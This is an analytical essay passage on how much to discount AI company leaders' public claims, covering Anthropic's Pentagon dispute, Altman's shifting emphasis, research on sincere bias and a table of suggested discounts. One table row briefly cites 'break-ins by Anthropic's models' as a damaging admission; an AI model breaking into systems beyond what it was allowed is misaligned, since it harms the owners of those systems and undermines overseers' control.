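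Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that some of its positions are more than advertising. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War declared the company a national security risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the conflict could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also warned that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" even if it wins.

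*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its views on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement of the rules and worse treatment in government contracts. The company says it expects to continue its advocacy. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggests that the company's legal commitment to humanity's long-term benefit could lead some investors to value its shares less.

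Anthropic also benefited from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days of Trump's order, and many AI researchers prefer to work for a company that turns down such contracts. But these benefits would have been hard to plan for, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a less damaging way to do it. The dispute shows that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and weapons, but not whether AI will speed up biology tenfold.

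Altman has also spoken against his apparent interest. In January 2025, two weeks after *Reflections*, rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and he told people to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). He did this a day before the Stargate announcement, when more excitement might have been useful. He lost little by correcting the rumours, because customers would soon have discovered the truth, but somebody trying to create as much hype as possible would not have done so.

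Personal wealth is a weaker explanation for the claims than the companies' needs. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, though he has money in related businesses such as Helion. Amodei writes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* that the company was worth $965 billion in June. At that price, a founder who owned 1% and gave away 80% of it would still keep $1.9 billion, so the pledge reduces the financial motive without removing it. Even if the founders gave away everything, power and reputation would remain as motives.

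### Lying, selective emphasis and sincere bias

An author can mislead readers by saying what he doesn't believe, by leaving out what would hurt his company, or by too easily believing what suits him. Each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Private forecasts, emails or budgets that contradict the essays | Little, since private statements and spending mostly match |
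| Selective emphasis | An author who stresses different things to different audiences or at different times | Strong for Altman, some for Anthropic |
| Sincere bias | Errors that favour the author, and neutral people who draw other conclusions from the same data | Likely, but hard to measure |

AI companies' spending is evidence that their leaders aren't lying about the main forecast. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Mills notes that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere. A company that privately expected progress to stop would be foolish to sign such contracts. The spending doesn't show that leaders are truthful about everything, however. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently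 candid" with it. A law firm later found that his conduct did not require his removal, and OpenAI reinstated him on the board, but the episode is a reason to check his claims about the company.

Selective emphasis is easier to demonstrate. Altman's warnings of 2015 and 2023 are nearly absent from the posts he wrote in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars. His beliefs seem to have changed much less than his choice of subject, so someone who read only the later posts would get a more optimistic view than Altman's own.

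Research on people with a stake in an outcome suggests that sincere bias is common and hard to avoid. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, and assigned one to argue for the injured man and the other for the driver. They paid participants for accurately predicting what the judge would award, but those arguing for the injured man still predicted much larger awards than those arguing for the driver. When participants learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. This suggests that the roles affected how people read the evidence. The leaders of AI labs have known their role for years, and it may have affected how they read the evidence about AI.

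Financial analysts show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) found that newly listed shares did worse when recommended by banks that had sold them than when recommended by other banks. The comparison doesn't show whether the analysts deceived their clients or themselves, but the result was the same for investors who followed their advice.

Bias of this kind may also depend on how close someone is to the work. In a 1990 study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who produced the data knew its weaknesses, and hostile outsiders distrusted it. The people most certain of it were committed to the programme but one step away from producing the data, as chief executives often are. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a commentator who sees something like this at Anthropic. He thinks the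 company sincerely believes that only it takes the danger seriously enough, and uses this belief to excuse one decision after another.

The sociologist Harro van Lente (1993) found that once people accept a technological promise, it tends to become a requirement. Funders pay for it, engineers work towards it, and rivals have to keep up. The standard example is Moore's law, which chipmakers turned into a schedule. Similarly, an essay that attracts money for datacenters makes its forecasts of better AI more likely to come true, even if the author exaggerated at first. This effect is weak for promises that need someone else to act, because investors' enthusiasm won't make an early cancer trial succeed or persuade Congress to pay a basic income.

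### How far to discount each kind of claim

A statement is good evidence only if its author would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose the head of a lab would announce that superintelligence is near 95% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it weren't. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that only to 54% after hearing the announcement. Suppose the same person would admit to a serious safety failure 30% of the time if it had happened, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. The admission should raise a reader's estimate from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a claim that serves its author's interests can be much weaker evidence than one that goes against them.

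| Kind of claim | Suggested discount |
|---|---|
| Admissions that hurt the company, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models | None, and they deserve more weight than its boasts |
| Revenue and other figures in a securities filing | Small, because errors carry legal liability |
| What AI will be able to do within about a year | Small, but allow up to three times as long |
| Dates for superintelligence | Large for the author's confidence, none for data that outsiders can check |
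| Cures, economic growth and falling prices | Large, so treat them as what might happen if most things go well |
| AI's dangers | Small for the danger itself, larger for the claim that one's own lab is the safest |
| Proposals for regulation | Depends on whether the author's company or its rivals would bear the cost |
| Sharing the gains with everyone | Nearly total, unless the company makes a binding commitment |

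Commercial interests are a reason to trust an author's word less, but they don't make the author's arguments any weaker. A reader who can follow Amodei's reasoning about clinical trials can judge it without knowing what he owns. These interests matter most where a reader has to take the author's word, as with claims about unreleased models or Altman's unexplained claim that the value of intelligence rises faster than exponentially, which is also the claim that justifies further investment.

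Helion is an example of why an author's forecasts about their own ventures need caution. Altman first invested in the company in 2014 and put in more money in 2021, when he wrote that it had a clear path to net electricity by 2024. He was probably sincere, since he was risking his own money, but his forecast was wrong in a way that favoured his investment.

Promises to share the wealth deserve the largest discount because a lab risks least by making them. If a lab forecasts a better model for next year and fails to deliver it, customers will notice within months. If it promises that everyone will share in the wealth of the 2030s, nobody can hold it to that for years, and by then it may have different leaders. OpenAI's offer to donate shares to a public fund deserves more credit than anything in Altman's essays about distributing the gains, because a government could accept the offer and put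 it in a contract.
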